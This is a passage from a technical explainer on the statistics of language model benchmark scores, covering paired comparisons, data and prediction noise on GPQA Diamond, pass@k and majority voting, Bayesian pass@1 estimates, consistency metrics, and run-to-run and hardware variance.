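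The floor in the bottom row also depends on how the gain is spread across the questions. If training raised the chance of success by 5 points on every question, ω² would be zero and there would be no floor. If instead the model went from never to always solving ten questions and did not change on the rest, the average gain would again be about 5 points, but the per-question gaps would have a standard deviation of 0.22 and the floor would be 4.4 points. This floor arises because another set of 198 questions might have contained six such questions, or 15. The average gain is about the same in both cases, so a paper claiming a small gain needs to publish its results question by question.

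The formula can also be solved for the number of questions a test needs. Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point difference with ω² = 1/9 and no prediction noise takes 969 questions, nearly five times Diamond's 198. With one answer per question and the prediction variances from the example above, it takes about 3,900.

Even a very large test leaves many rankings uncertain. Kotawala counts a gap as resolved only if it is at least 2.80 standard errors wide. On a leaderboard for MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions, four of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten were too small to meet this standard. In the invented comparison of models A and B, resolving the gap would take 614 questions if the true gap were the observed 5.1 points.

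All of these figures require variances as inputs. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, objects that Miller never checked the planning example against the spread of real scores. Measured variances are a better answer to that objection than more theory.

### What the noise measures in practice

Wang, a researcher at Meta, collected millions of question-level results from public leaderboards and controlled experiments, and applied the paired formula to every pair of models on each test. Where models had answered each question several times, the analysis also separated data noise from prediction noise. The figures exclude pairs whose scores differ by more than five standard errors, because the better model is already clear in those cases.

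The first result is a rule of thumb. With one answer per question, the standard error of the difference between two models is about the same as the standard error of one model's score:

SE(A − B) ≈ SE(A) = √(p(1 − p)/n)

This amounts to a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' marks, the middle of Anthropic's range. Miller's example implies a correlation of only 0.17 between single answers. On Diamond, the rule gives a standard error of 3.6 points for two models near 50%. A difference between single passes must exceed 7 points to be significant, and a true gain must be about 10 points for the test to detect it 80% of the time.

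Wang explains the rule with a simple model of question difficulty. It assumes that both language models have the same success probability u on any given question, and that u follows a Beta distribution with parameters p and 1 − p, a U-shaped curve on which most questions are either easy or hard. The variance of the difference is then twice the average of u(1 − u), which equals p(1 − p). In this idealised case, all the paired noise is prediction noise because the two models never differ in success probability.

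The measurements come close to this. Wang's second result is that prediction noise usually exceeds data noise in paired comparisons. On MATH500, with 1,000 answers per question, prediction noise was around twice as large as data noise for pairs of different finished models. If that ratio held on Diamond for models near 50% accuracy, data noise would put the floor at about 4.5 points, which is lower than in Miller's example but still above many published gains.

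Data noise is far smaller between versions of one model. The project's results page, *Measuring all the noises of LLM evals* (2026), covers 150 models from training runs, tested on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. With one answer per task, the paired standard error was 1.9 points, but the data noise was only 0.22 points. That implies a standard deviation of about 0.05 for the gaps between true success probabilities, half the value assumed in the table above. If the gaps varied as little on Diamond, the floor would be about 1 point.

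Averaging therefore helps a great deal in the comparisons that interest people who develop training methods. Wang gives an example from SWE-bench Verified, comparing two training runs that started from the same checkpoint (a saved version of a model). With one answer per task, a paired analysis put the better run 1.7 standard errors ahead. Averaging over five consecutive checkpoints increased the lead to 3.5 standard errors.

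Wang's best-known example is HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, with two models near 50% accuracy.

| Analysis | Standard error of the difference | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per question | 5.5 | 11 |
| Unpaired, many answers averaged | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, one answer per question | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, many answers averaged | 1–2 | 2–4 |

(Wang's table rounds the first row up to 6 and 12 points, although the calculation beside it gives 11.) Pairing or averaging alone helps only modestly because each addresses only one source of noise. Pairing removes the variation in question difficulty that the models share, and averaging reduces the randomness of single answers, so the large improvement comes from using both.

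If Diamond's 198 questions behaved like HumanEval's, the figures in the last row would fall to between 1.8 and 3.6 points. This is the most favourable reading of small gains that the theory allows, but HumanEval is a coding test on which a model can't guess. The figures are also thresholds for significance. The true gain would have to be 1.43 times as large, or between 2.6 and 5.2 points, for a comparison to detect it 80% of the time.

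The rule of thumb fails for models that score near the guessing level. Wang found that on multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, the noise in comparing such models is closer to that of two independent models. One model's lucky guesses are unrelated to the other's, so pairing their answers by question reduces the noise only a little. For two models at about 25% on Diamond, the standard error of the difference rises to as much as 4.4 points, and a single pass has to show a gap of about 8.5 points to stand out from the noise. Many of the small models in papers about training methods score at or just above this level.

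Repeated answers from a trained model also can't show how another run of the same training recipe would have turned out. Sampling more answers doesn't reduce this training-run noise.

### Does data noise count?

There is a minimum detectable gain only if data noise counts as noise, and statisticians disagree about when it does. Suppose one researcher says that model B scores higher than model A on Diamond, and another says that B is better at graduate-level science. The first claim is about 198 particular questions, and anyone who checks it will use the same ones, so the luck of their selection can't change the result. The second claim also covers questions that nobody has written yet.

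*Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) defends the narrower target, arguing that when two models take the same published test and the test itself is of interest, the spread in difficulty between questions "is not sampling noise". Kotawala goes further, writing that without a wider population of questions the gap between two models is a fixed quantity and needs no significance test. That holds for models that always give the same answer. When answers are sampled, the gap between the models' true success rates on these 198 questions is fixed but unknown, and a researcher still has to allow for prediction noise when estimating it.

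Anthropic takes the opposite view, that what matters is the average over the "question universe" the test's questions came from. A conclusion should still hold on a new test of the same difficulty. Wang accepts both targets but thinks the narrow one seldom applies. It suits a driving-theory test with a published list of questions, where the aim is to learn that list. Most tests are meant to measure an underlying ability, and for those, Wang writes, "the data noise must not be ignored".

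Wang illustrates this with 100 true-or-false questions, on which model A always gets the same 50 right and model B always gets the same 52 right. There is no prediction noise, so B is certainly better on this test. But the number of right answers among 100 random questions has a standard deviation of five, so a lead of two is poor evidence that B would also score higher on another 100 questions.

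Whether a gain on Diamond is significant can depend on whether the target is the 198 questions themselves or the wider population of questions they represent. With 64 answers per question from each model and the prediction variances in Miller's example, a measured gain of 3 points has a standard error of 0.5 points if only the 198 questions matter. The gain is nearly six times the standard error, which is overwhelming evidence. For the wider population, data noise must be included. If the two models are loosely related, this raises the standard error to 2.1 points, and the gain is no longer significant. If they are closely related (a standard deviation of 0.1), the standard error is 0.9 points and the gain remains significant.

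*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which covers only the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which covers the wider population of similar questions. It estimates both for 22 frontier models on GPQA Diamond and two other tests. On Diamond, some pairs of models could differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The paper also shows that the usual standard error gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy, because it includes the noise from sampling questions. It is therefore the wrong formula for anyone interested only in these questions.

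NIST leaves the choice of target to evaluators but tells them to state it. It also offers a regression model that can narrow the intervals for generalized accuracy by estimating a difficulty for each question and an ability for each language model. The gain in precision comes from extra assumptions about how difficulty and ability combine, which the evaluator has to check.

The wider target is the right one for claims that reasoning has generalised, because a claim that mathematics training improved a model's scientific reasoning covers more than 198 questions. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions* defends the narrow target elsewhere, but it also treats whether RL narrows the range of problems a model can solve as a question about a population of tasks.

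Diamond's questions came from hired writers and passed a strict filter, so they are not a random sample of any larger set of questions. The "universe" can therefore only mean the questions that the same procedure would have produced on another occasion, which is much narrower than graduate-level science. The standard error is best treated as a minimum, because it covers only the chance variation in which questions that procedure produces. A claim about science in general carries further uncertainty that no formula measures.

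The formulas also treat the questions as independent. When questions come in related groups, each adds less information than an unrelated one would. If groups of m questions have a correlation of ρ within each group, the variance of the score grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Anthropic found that allowing for such groups, for example several questions about one passage of text, could more than triple the standard error on popular tests.

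Qiu tested this with school mathematics problems generated from templates. When 100 problems came from 100 different templates, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. With ten templates and ten variants of each, it was 9.2 points. The increase predicted from preliminary data on 15 other questions was a factor of 3.49, close to the measured 3.52, which suggests that variances estimated from earlier results can be good enough for planning.

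Diamond's questions do not share passages or templates, so any such effect should be much smaller. But questions by the same writer or on the same narrow topic may still resemble each other. If the questions fell into groups of three, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the standard error would grow by about 10%, from 3.6 to 3.9 points.

### When the normal approximation fails

The factor of 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, the bell curve. The central limit theorem (CLT) guarantees that the average of independent marks follows this curve more closely as their number grows, but it gives no minimum number. Wang treats the approximation as adequate above about 100 questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that it is unsafe below a few hundred.

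They tested the intervals on simulated data, where the true accuracy is known. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0% and 100%, and for each one generated 200 sets of results at each test size (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). Then they counted how often each method's interval contained the true value. With 100 questions, the normal 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. Intervals from the bootstrap, which resamples the existing questions many times, were also too narrow.

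The simulations stop at 100 questions, so they don't show whether the approximation is safe at 198. Bowyer and colleagues also say there is no fixed number of questions above which it becomes safe. They recommend alternatives including the Wilson interval, which calculates the standard error from each candidate value of the true accuracy instead of from the observed score. Applying both formulas to Diamond shows where the choice between them matters.

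| Correct answers out of 198 | Normal 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 99 (50.0%) | 43.0 to 57.0 | 43.1 to 56.9 |
| 190 (96.0%) | 93.2 to 98.7 | 92.2 to 97.9 |

In the middle of the scale, the two intervals are nearly the same. Near the ceiling, the normal interval sits almost a point too high, and above about 98% it would extend past 100%. If a model answered every question correctly, the interval would have zero width, even though 198 correct answers don't prove that the model never errs. The criticism therefore applies to Diamond mainly when people use it to rank frontier models, and matters little for a single score between 40% and 60%.

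Comparisons need more caution, because only the questions on which two models differ help show which is better. In the earlier example, models A and B differed on just 40 of the 198 questions, with B doing better on 25 and A on 15. If the models were equally good, the probability of a split at least this uneven would be 0.11 by the normal approximation and 0.15 by the exact calculation, which treats the 40 questions as tosses of a fair coin. Bowyer and colleagues found that all the non-Bayesian methods they tried gave intervals that were too narrow for paired comparisons on small tests. They recommend a Bayesian calculation that starts by treating all accuracies as equally likely and estimates the correlation between the two models along with their scores.

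## What avg@k, pass@k and majority voting measure

Researchers who sample k answers to every question can score them in several ways. Only the plain average (avg@k) estimates how often a single answer is right. Other measures give the chance that at least one of the k answers is right (pass@k), that the most common answer is right (majority voting), or that all k are right. These scores have similar names and all run from 0% to 100%, but a score of one kind can't be compared with a score of another.

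### One name for one answer or 64

One pass over a test and an average over 64 passes both estimate pass@1, but the average has much less prediction noise. Papers use the name "pass@1" for either, so readers can't judge a score's precision from the name.

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar et al., 2025) lists the settings behind the published AIME 2024 scores of 21 reasoning models. The number of answers per question was 64 for the models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, 32 for Open-RS, 16 for DeepScaleR, 5 for OpenThinker, 4 for LIMR and 1 for Oat-Zero. AIME 2024 has 30 questions, so if the prediction variance is 1/6, as in Miller's example, prediction noise alone gives a standard error of 7.5 points with one answer per question and 0.9 points with 64.

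The Oat-Zero score also comes from a temperature of zero, so it estimates a slightly different quantity from the many scores sampled at 0.6. Two models in the list have 64 answers per question at temperature zero. Those answers should be identical apart from small hardware and software effects, so they provide little more information than a single answer.

### At least one right answer: pass@k

Pass@k counts a problem as solved if at least one of k answers is correct. It comes from code generation, where a programmer can run all k programs against the test cases and keep one that works.

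The simplest way to estimate it is to sample exactly k answers and check whether any is right, but this gives only a 0 or a 1 for each question. A steadier method samples n answers, with n at least as large as k, and counts the c correct ones. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k of the n answers, and C(n − c, k) of those choices contain only wrong ones. The estimate for the question is therefore

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

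Suppose a model gives eight answers to a question and two are right. There are C(8, 4) = 70 ways to choose four of the eight, and C(6, 4) = 15 of them miss both correct answers. The estimate of pass@4 is therefore 1 − 15/70 = 0.79, while avg@8 is 2/8 = 0.25.

The estimator is unbiased because every set of four answers is an equally good sample. Putting the observed average into 1 − (1 − p)^k, which gives 0.68 here, underestimates pass@k on average, because errors in the estimate of p don't cancel out when 1 − p is raised to a power. For k = 1, the unbiased estimator reduces to c/n, the ordinary average.

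On a four-option test, pass@k mostly rewards guessing. A model that picks letters at random has a 0.75 chance of being wrong on each attempt, so its pass@k is 1 − 0.75^k.

| Answers per question (k) | Average score of a blind guesser | pass@k of a blind guesser |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 4 | 25% | 68% |
| 8 | 25% | 90% |
| 16 | 25% | 99% |

At k = 16, a model that knows no science would "solve" about 196 of the 198 Diamond questions.

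Pass@k can also fall when a model has lost no ability. A model that always answers 20% of the questions correctly, and picks one of the four options at random in each sample for the rest, has an average of 40% and a pass@16 of 99%. If training makes it repeat one arbitrary letter for each of the remaining questions, the expected average is still 40%, but pass@16 drops to 40%. A fall in pass@k on Diamond is therefore poor evidence that a model has lost the ability to solve questions it could solve before.

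### The most common answer: majority voting

In majority voting, the grader marks only the letter or number that appears most often among the k answers to a question. Unlike pass@k, majority voting picks the final answer without an answer key, so an ordinary user could do it. A blind guesser still scores 25% under majority voting.

As the number of votes grows, the majority-vote score on each question approaches 1 if the correct option is the model's most probable answer and 0 if a wrong option is, however small the lead. If a model gives the correct option 34% of the time and a particular wrong option 36%, the vote eventually goes to the wrong one. Training that swaps those two figures raises the average score on that question by 2 percentage points and, with enough votes, the majority-vote score by nearly 100.

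Two invented models show how much the choice of measure can matter. On every question, model C picks the correct option 40% of the time and each of the other three 20% of the time. Model D is always right on 60% of the questions, and on each of the rest it always picks the same wrong option.

| Measure | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 40% | 60% |
| Majority vote over very many answers | 100% | 60% |
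| At least one of 16 answers right (pass@16) | almost 100% | 60% |
| All 16 answers right | almost 0% | 60% |

D is the better model if you read only one answer, but C is better if you can sample several and take a majority vote. A paper that compared C's majority-vote score with D's average score would report a 40-point lead for C, even though C is 20 points behind D on a single answer.

### What pass@k is used to argue

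Pass@k has become important in the debate about what RL adds to a model. If RL teaches new ways of solving problems, the trained model should solve some questions that the base model can't solve in any reasonable number of attempts. But if RL only makes the base model's correct answers more frequent, the base model should catch up when both have many attempts.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025; a different team from Yu and colleagues) tested this on mathematics, code and questions about images in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics, they mainly compared four base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions that other researchers had trained by RL on GSM8K and MATH. Both models in each pair received the same prompt, without worked examples, and answered at a temperature of 0.6. The team drew 128 answers per question on most of the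 mathematics tests and 1,024 on AIME 2024.

The RL models scored higher at k = 1, but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics test, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, while the RL version solved 19, all among those 23. Yue and colleagues concluded that RL concentrates a model on answers it could already produce and makes it lose some rarer ones. In contrast, a model distilled by SFT on solutions from the stronger DeepSeek-R1 beat its own base model at every k they tried.

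They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model themselves on 2,000 competition problems from a collection called Omni-MATH, and tested it as training went on.

| RL steps | Omni-MATH, 821 unseen problems: pass@1 | pass@256 | MATH500: pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

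Most of the fall in pass@256 came after step 150. Over the same period, pass@1 rose by 16.4 points on the 2,000 training problems but by only 3.2 points on the unseen ones, so the model was increasingly fitting the problems it trained on. Overtraining on this small set may explain much of the narrowing in this run. The team also compared six RL algorithms. On MATH500, all six trained models had a slightly higher pass@256 than the base model (96.4% to 97.4%, against 96.2%), and three of the six also scored higher than it on the unseen Omni-MATH problems. These results fit poorly with the team's statement that base models overtake RL models on every benchmark, unless that happens at a larger k.

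Lucky guesses are a problem here too. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses per problem would include the right answer on 64% of the problems. To limit this, the team removed multiple-choice questions from the image tests and read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On AIME 2024, the base model had at least one sound solution to five of six such problems, and the RL model to four of six. On GSM8K, the figures were 24 of 25 and 23 of 25. These checks make it unlikely that guessing produced the whole effect, although the AIME sample is tiny.

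RL usually makes a model's answers more alike, which lowers pass@k even if the model has lost no skill. This explains only part of the gap in pass@k between the RL model and the base model. When the team raised the RL model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's, its pass@k rose slightly but stayed below the base model's.

The harder objection is to the claim that the base model "already could" solve a problem. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time, independently of the others. It will complete the solution about once in a million attempts. If RL raises the success rate of each step to 95%, the model will succeed 36% of the time. No practical number of samples from the base model would have produced that solution, even though in one sense RL only made it more likely. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with an astronomically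 large k even random tokens would contain a solution, but reply that their base models succeed at realistic values of k. That is a good reply for the problems they tested, but not for problems that need much longer solutions.

They also don't show whether longer RL training would extend a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) takes the opposite view in its title, arguing that RL can do this if the training follows a curriculum, a planned sequence of material.

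Neither position rules out transfer to other subjects. If mathematics training made a model produce correct science answers more often, that would be a real improvement in pass@1 on Diamond, even if the base model matched its pass@256. The experiments can't show whether this happens, because the test that Yue and colleagues call out-of-domain, MATH500, is also mathematics.

### A test for lost diversity

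Hochlehnert and colleagues looked for the same loss of variety using fewer attempts per question. They compared three RL models and one SFT model with the models they were trained from, at k = 1, 5 and 10, on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023 (another American contest, with 40 questions in this version). The table shows their results averaged over the three tests.

| Model | Training | Change in pass@1 | Change in pass@5 | Change in pass@10 |
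|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3 | RL | −0.1 | −0.1 | +1.1 |
| DeepScaleR | RL | +6.5 | +0.8 | +0.2 |
| II-Thought | RL | +3.2 | −0.8 | −0.7 |
| S1.1-7B | SFT | +7.8 | +10.3 | +11.2 |

They concluded that diversity did not consistently collapse, and the RL models did stay close to their starting points at k = 10. But the two RL models that had gained at k = 1 had lost almost all of that gain by k = 5. We would expect this if RL mainly made existing answers more frequent. The SFT model's growing lead also matches the result for distillation.

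This test is inconclusive, however. It stops at k = 10, while the crossovers in the other study mostly came at larger k. Its RL models started from a distilled model, not a base model. Arithmetic alone also shrinks gains at larger k. When the chance of success on a question rises from 30% to 40%, pass@10 rises only from 97% to 99%. On tests of 30 or 40 questions, most of the changes at k = 5 and k = 10 amount to about one question or less.

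### A Bayesian average with an interval

Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, argue that researchers should stop ranking models by pass@k and use a Bayesian estimate of pass@1. A Bayesian calculation starts from a prior, a distribution that describes what is plausible before any data arrive, and updates it with the results. For right-or-wrong marks, their standard prior treats every success probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After a model gets c of N answers right, the average of the updated distribution (the posterior mean) for that question is

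m = (c + 1)/(N + 2)

This is the score the model would have if it had given two extra answers, one right and one wrong. The estimate for a test of M questions, μ, is the average of the m values, and its standard deviation is

σ = √(Σ m(1 − m)/(N + 3))/M

In the four-question example from the background section, the model got 4, 3, 1 and 0 of its four answers right. The m values are 5/6, 4/6, 2/6 and 1/6, so μ is 50% and σ is 8.0 points. With a normal approximation, which is rough for so few questions, the 95% credible interval runs from 34% to 66%. Given the prior and the data, there is a 95% probability that the true success rate on these four questions is in that range.

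For more than two kinds of outcome, the prior becomes a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over probabilities that add up to 1. The uniform version adds one imaginary answer of each kind to the observed counts. An evaluator could use this prior to count unreadable answers separately from wrong ones, which would help show whether a gain on Diamond came from clearer formatting.

For right-or-wrong marks, the estimate is a simple function of the ordinary average:

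μ = (1 + N × avg@N)/(N + 2)

μ therefore puts models in the same order as avg@N if they all gave the same number of answers. Otherwise the order can change. For example, a model that averages 40% over four answers per question gets a μ of 43.3%, which is higher than the 41.3% for a model that averages 41% over 64. The prior also pulls scores towards 50%, so a blind guesser with four answers per question gets about 33% instead of 25%. For both reasons, μ shouldn't appear in the same table as ordinary scores.

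What the method adds to the average is a rule for deciding when a difference counts. Hariri and colleagues give two versions. The simple one is not to declare a winner when the credible intervals overlap. The other calculates

z = |μ_A − μ_B|/√(σ_A² + σ_B²)

and accepts the ranking with 95% confidence if z exceeds 1.645. The first version is much stricter. With eight answers per Diamond question, and success probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, two models need averages about 2.7 points apart to satisfy the z rule and about 4.5 points apart for their 95% intervals to separate. Both versions cover prediction noise only. As N grows, σ shrinks to zero, so the rules apply to claims about these particular questions and not to graduate-level science.

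The team tested the method on simulated models, whose true success probabilities on 30 questions they had set. Two of these models had true averages of 60.8% and 62.1%, a gap of 1.3 points. With 80 answers per question, the estimate ranked them correctly 83.7% of the time. Reaching 95% took about 199 answers per question, or nearly 6,000 from each model. On Diamond, the same total would be about 30 answers per question.

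They then collected 80 answers per question from 20 real models on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and two university-run contests, HMMT and BrUMO. After ten answers per question, the order of the models by average agreed closely with the final order (a rank correlation above 0.9). For a group of 11 models, an exact match took an average of 44 answers per question on HMMT and 27 on BrUMO, compared with about 70 and 49 for the best version of pass@k. In the least favourable resamplings of the data, the order on AIME 2025 had not settled after 80 answers. Once the team allowed for uncertainty, the 20 models shared only 11 distinct ranks on that test.

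The comparison puts pass@k at a disadvantage because the "final order" was the order by average over all 80 answers, and an average naturally approaches its own final value faster than a different measure does. The result is a good reason not to substitute pass@k for pass@1, but it is no objection to using pass@k to study what a model can do in many attempts.

### Right every time

Other measures ask for consistency. Junnan Liu and colleagues proposed G-Pass@k in *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?* (2024). It is the probability that at least a share τ of k sampled answers are correct. A τ just above zero gives pass@k, and a τ of 1 requires all k to be correct, a measure that other papers write as pass^k. The estimate counts sets of answers in the same way as before:

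G-Pass@k = Σ C(c, j) × C(n − c, k − j)/C(n, k), summed over j from τk (rounded up) to the smaller of c and k

For the earlier question with two right answers out of eight, four answers drawn from those eight have a 0.79 probability of including at least one right answer, a 0.21 probability of including at least two, and no chance of all being right.

Requiring every sampled answer to a question to be right removes most of the credit for random guessing. Random guesses on a Diamond question are right four times out of four only 0.4% of the time. But a model that repeats the same lucky guess in every sample still gets credit, so the measure can't distinguish that from knowledge.

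Models from 2024 scored much lower when every sampled answer had to be right. On questions from Chinese college entrance examinations, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct had an 80.3% probability of getting at least one of 16 answers right and a 56.9% probability of getting all 16 right. It scored 72.7% with a single answer at temperature zero. On problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, the same two probabilities were 50.4% and 4.1%. The Putnam set is very small, though. All the temperature-zero scores on it are multiples of 9.1%, which suggests it has 11 problems.

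The gap has narrowed for the best models but hasn't closed. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The questions come in families of four close variants. The top five models scored 96% to 98% on a single try, and all five reached 100% when one success within a family was enough. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

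Repetition alone explains part of this drop, since a model that is right 97% of the time, independently on each try, will get four in a row right only 88.5% of the time. Kelly and colleagues also deliberately chose awkward questions, building each family around one that at least one of five models had got wrong in four tries, so the 85.8% does not estimate reliability on easy questions in general. It does show that a model with a near-perfect average can still fail in ways a user would soon notice.

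When a training method raises the Diamond score by 5 points, the consistency measures help to show whether the model has learned to answer ten more questions reliably or has become slightly more likely to answer many questions correctly. The share of questions with all answers right would rise by 5 points in the first case and might hardly change in the second.

### How many answers are enough

Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs with different random seeds for tests as small as AIME. The Diamond evaluations described earlier use between five and 64 answers per question. A longer test needs fewer answers per question because the remaining prediction noise depends on the total number of answers. Ten answers to each Diamond question make 1,980 in all, slightly more than the 1,920 from 64 answers to each of the 30 AIME questions.

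More answers per question stop helping once prediction noise is small compared with data noise. In a comparison of two models, the two kinds of noise are equal when k is the sum of the models' prediction variances divided by ω², the data variance of the comparison. If each prediction variance is 1/6, that k is four for the loosely related models in the previous section (ω² = 1/12) and 33 for the closely related ones (ω² = 0.01). Four times as many answers bring the standard error to within 12% of the floor set by data noise. This takes 16 answers per question for loosely related models, but about 130 for a model and its own earlier version, which is the comparison that most papers on training methods make. The standard error has no such floor if the claim is only about the 198 questions themselves.

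Pass@k takes more sampling, because its estimator is steady only when n, the number of samples per question, is much larger than k. Yue and colleagues set n equal to the largest k on each curve, so at that point every question counts as either solved or unsolved. With 256 samples, a question that a model solves once in 256 attempts on average would count as solved in 63% of experiments and unsolved in the other 37%.

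## Repeated runs of unchanged models

When researchers test the same model twice, any difference between the two scores comes from the testing. Repeated runs therefore show how large a "gain" can appear without any training. Some of the error is random, raising the score in one run and lowering it in another, and averaging over runs reduces it. The rest is systematic error, which shifts every run in the same direction. Averaging does not remove it, so the mean score can be wrong even when its standard error is small.

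### Sixty-four passes over GPQA Diamond

Sun, Lin and colleagues (2025) provide the most detailed data on GPQA Diamond in *Evaluation is All You Need*. They tested four models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, that DeepSeek had made by SFT on R1's answers. Each model answered every question 64 times at a temperature of 0.6, and the paper lists the score of each pass. The standard deviations below are calculated from those scores.

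| Parameters | Average of 64 passes | Lowest and highest pass | Standard deviation of one pass | Average of first 4 | Average of first 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 40.3 | 34.3 to 48.0 | 3.1 | 37.9 | 40.2 |
| 7 billion | 54.7 | 47.0 to 63.6 | 3.2 | 53.5 | 54.6 |
| 14 billion | 61.3 | 55.6 to 65.2 | 2.2 | 63.6 | 61.5 |
| 32 billion | 67.4 | 61.1 to 75.8 | 2.3 | 65.9 | 67.5 |

The smallest model's best pass scored higher than the 7-billion-parameter model's worst pass, although the two models' average scores are 14 points apart. If a researcher tested the 7-billion-parameter model twice without changing anything, the second score would be at least 5 points higher than the first about one time in seven.

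These measurements fit the theory fairly well. A prediction variance of 1/6, the value in Miller's example, implies a standard deviation of 2.9 points for a single pass. Prediction noise makes up about 80% of single-pass variance for the two smaller models, but less than half for the two larger ones. Averaging therefore helps most with the small models that researchers usually train.

With 32 passes, all four averages were within half a point of the 64-pass result on Diamond, and most were within a point on AIME. This comparison makes the shorter run look slightly more accurate than it is, because the 64 passes include the same 32. For the smallest model, an average of 32 passes has a standard error of about 0.55 points.

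Sun and colleagues also propose a rule for choosing the number of passes. If the scores from single passes have a standard deviation of s, then (1.645 × s/ε)² passes give a 90% chance that the average lies within ε points of the model's long-run score. For a one-point margin, the four models need 26, 28, 14 and 14 passes on Diamond, and between 73 and 116 on AIME 2024. DeepSeek uses 64 passes for every test, which by this rule is more than Diamond requires but too few for AIME.

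As a control, the team repeated each 64-pass run with identical settings. On Diamond, the two averages differed by 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.1 points, about what prediction noise should produce. On AIME 2024, the repeats agreed more closely than expected. Of the 20 models in the full study, 18 had the same average to a tenth of a point in both runs, though with fresh random draws a given model's averages would match only about once in 25 tries. The second run probably reused many of the first run's random draws. The team used these repeats as the baseline for judging other effects, so an effect that exceeds the baseline may still be ordinary prediction noise.

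A reported avg@16 can also be little more precise than a score from one answer per question if all 16 answers use the same seed. In a separate experiment, Sun and colleagues chose 16 seeds and, for each one, had each model answer every question 16 times. The smallest model's score stopped changing after one or two passes because the later answers were effectively copies. Its Diamond scores for the 16 seeds ranged from 36.1% to 46.0%, about as widely as scores from single passes.

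### Smaller tests, larger swings

Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters with 20 seeds each on AIME 2024, AMC 2023 and MATH500. They report that scores had standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across seeds and were least stable on AIME and AMC.

The upper figure of 15 points is too high for a standard deviation and is more likely the difference between the best and worst seeds. If a model's answers to different questions are independent, the standard deviation of one pass over 30 questions can't exceed 9.1 points. The paper's table of results for a larger set of models has no standard deviation above 9.0 on these contests.

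GPQA Diamond has 6.6 times as many questions as AIME, so similar answering behaviour would produce 2.6 times less noise. A standard deviation of 5 to 9 points on AIME corresponds to about 2 to 3.5 points on Diamond, which matches the 64-pass data. On MATH500, which has 500 questions, the standard deviation was below 2 points for most models. Warnings about double-digit swings on AIME therefore don't apply directly to Diamond. But the gains that papers report on Diamond are also smaller, and often no larger than the standard deviation of a single pass.

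*Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), which describes two Microsoft models, plots the distribution of 50 runs on AIME 2025 for each of several models. The scores of a 70-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 ranged from 30% to 70%, and those of OpenAI's o3-mini from 70% to 100%, though the plots are smoothed curves, which may exaggerate the extremes. The distribution for Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which averaged 78.0%, hardly overlapped with the distilled model's but largely overlapped with o3-mini's. A single run of each model could therefore show that Phi-4-reasoning-plus was better than the distilled model, but not whether it was better than o3-mini. Even two five-run averages for the same model could differ by 5 to 10 points.

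On Diamond, the run-to-run standard deviations for seven models in the same report range from 0.6 points (o3-mini at its high setting) to 2.7 points (Phi-4-reasoning). Phi-4-reasoning scored 67.1%, and Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which had further RL on about 6,000 mathematics problems, scored 69.3%. The strength of the evidence for this 2.2-point gain depends on the number of passes per model, but one note in the report implies five and another gives 64. Counting prediction noise alone, the gain is 1.4 standard errors with five passes and about five standard errors with 64.

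The problem also occurs outside mathematics and science. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) ran four reasoning models 30 times each on HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several texts. The score distributions overlapped so much that comparing a single run of each model could reverse the ranking.

### Hardware, and why temperature zero is no escape

Repeated runs often give different answers if the hardware changes, even at a temperature of zero, which should make the answers identical. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced the cause to rounding. A computer stores numbers with limited precision and rounds after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. The order depends on the type and number of graphics processors (GPUs) and on how many questions they process at once.

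Such differences matter when two candidate tokens are nearly tied. In one of the paper's examples, the words "have" and "know" had probabilities of 46.65% and 46.64% in one run, while in another run "know" led by about 6 percentage points. Choosing a different word at that point can change the rest of the response.

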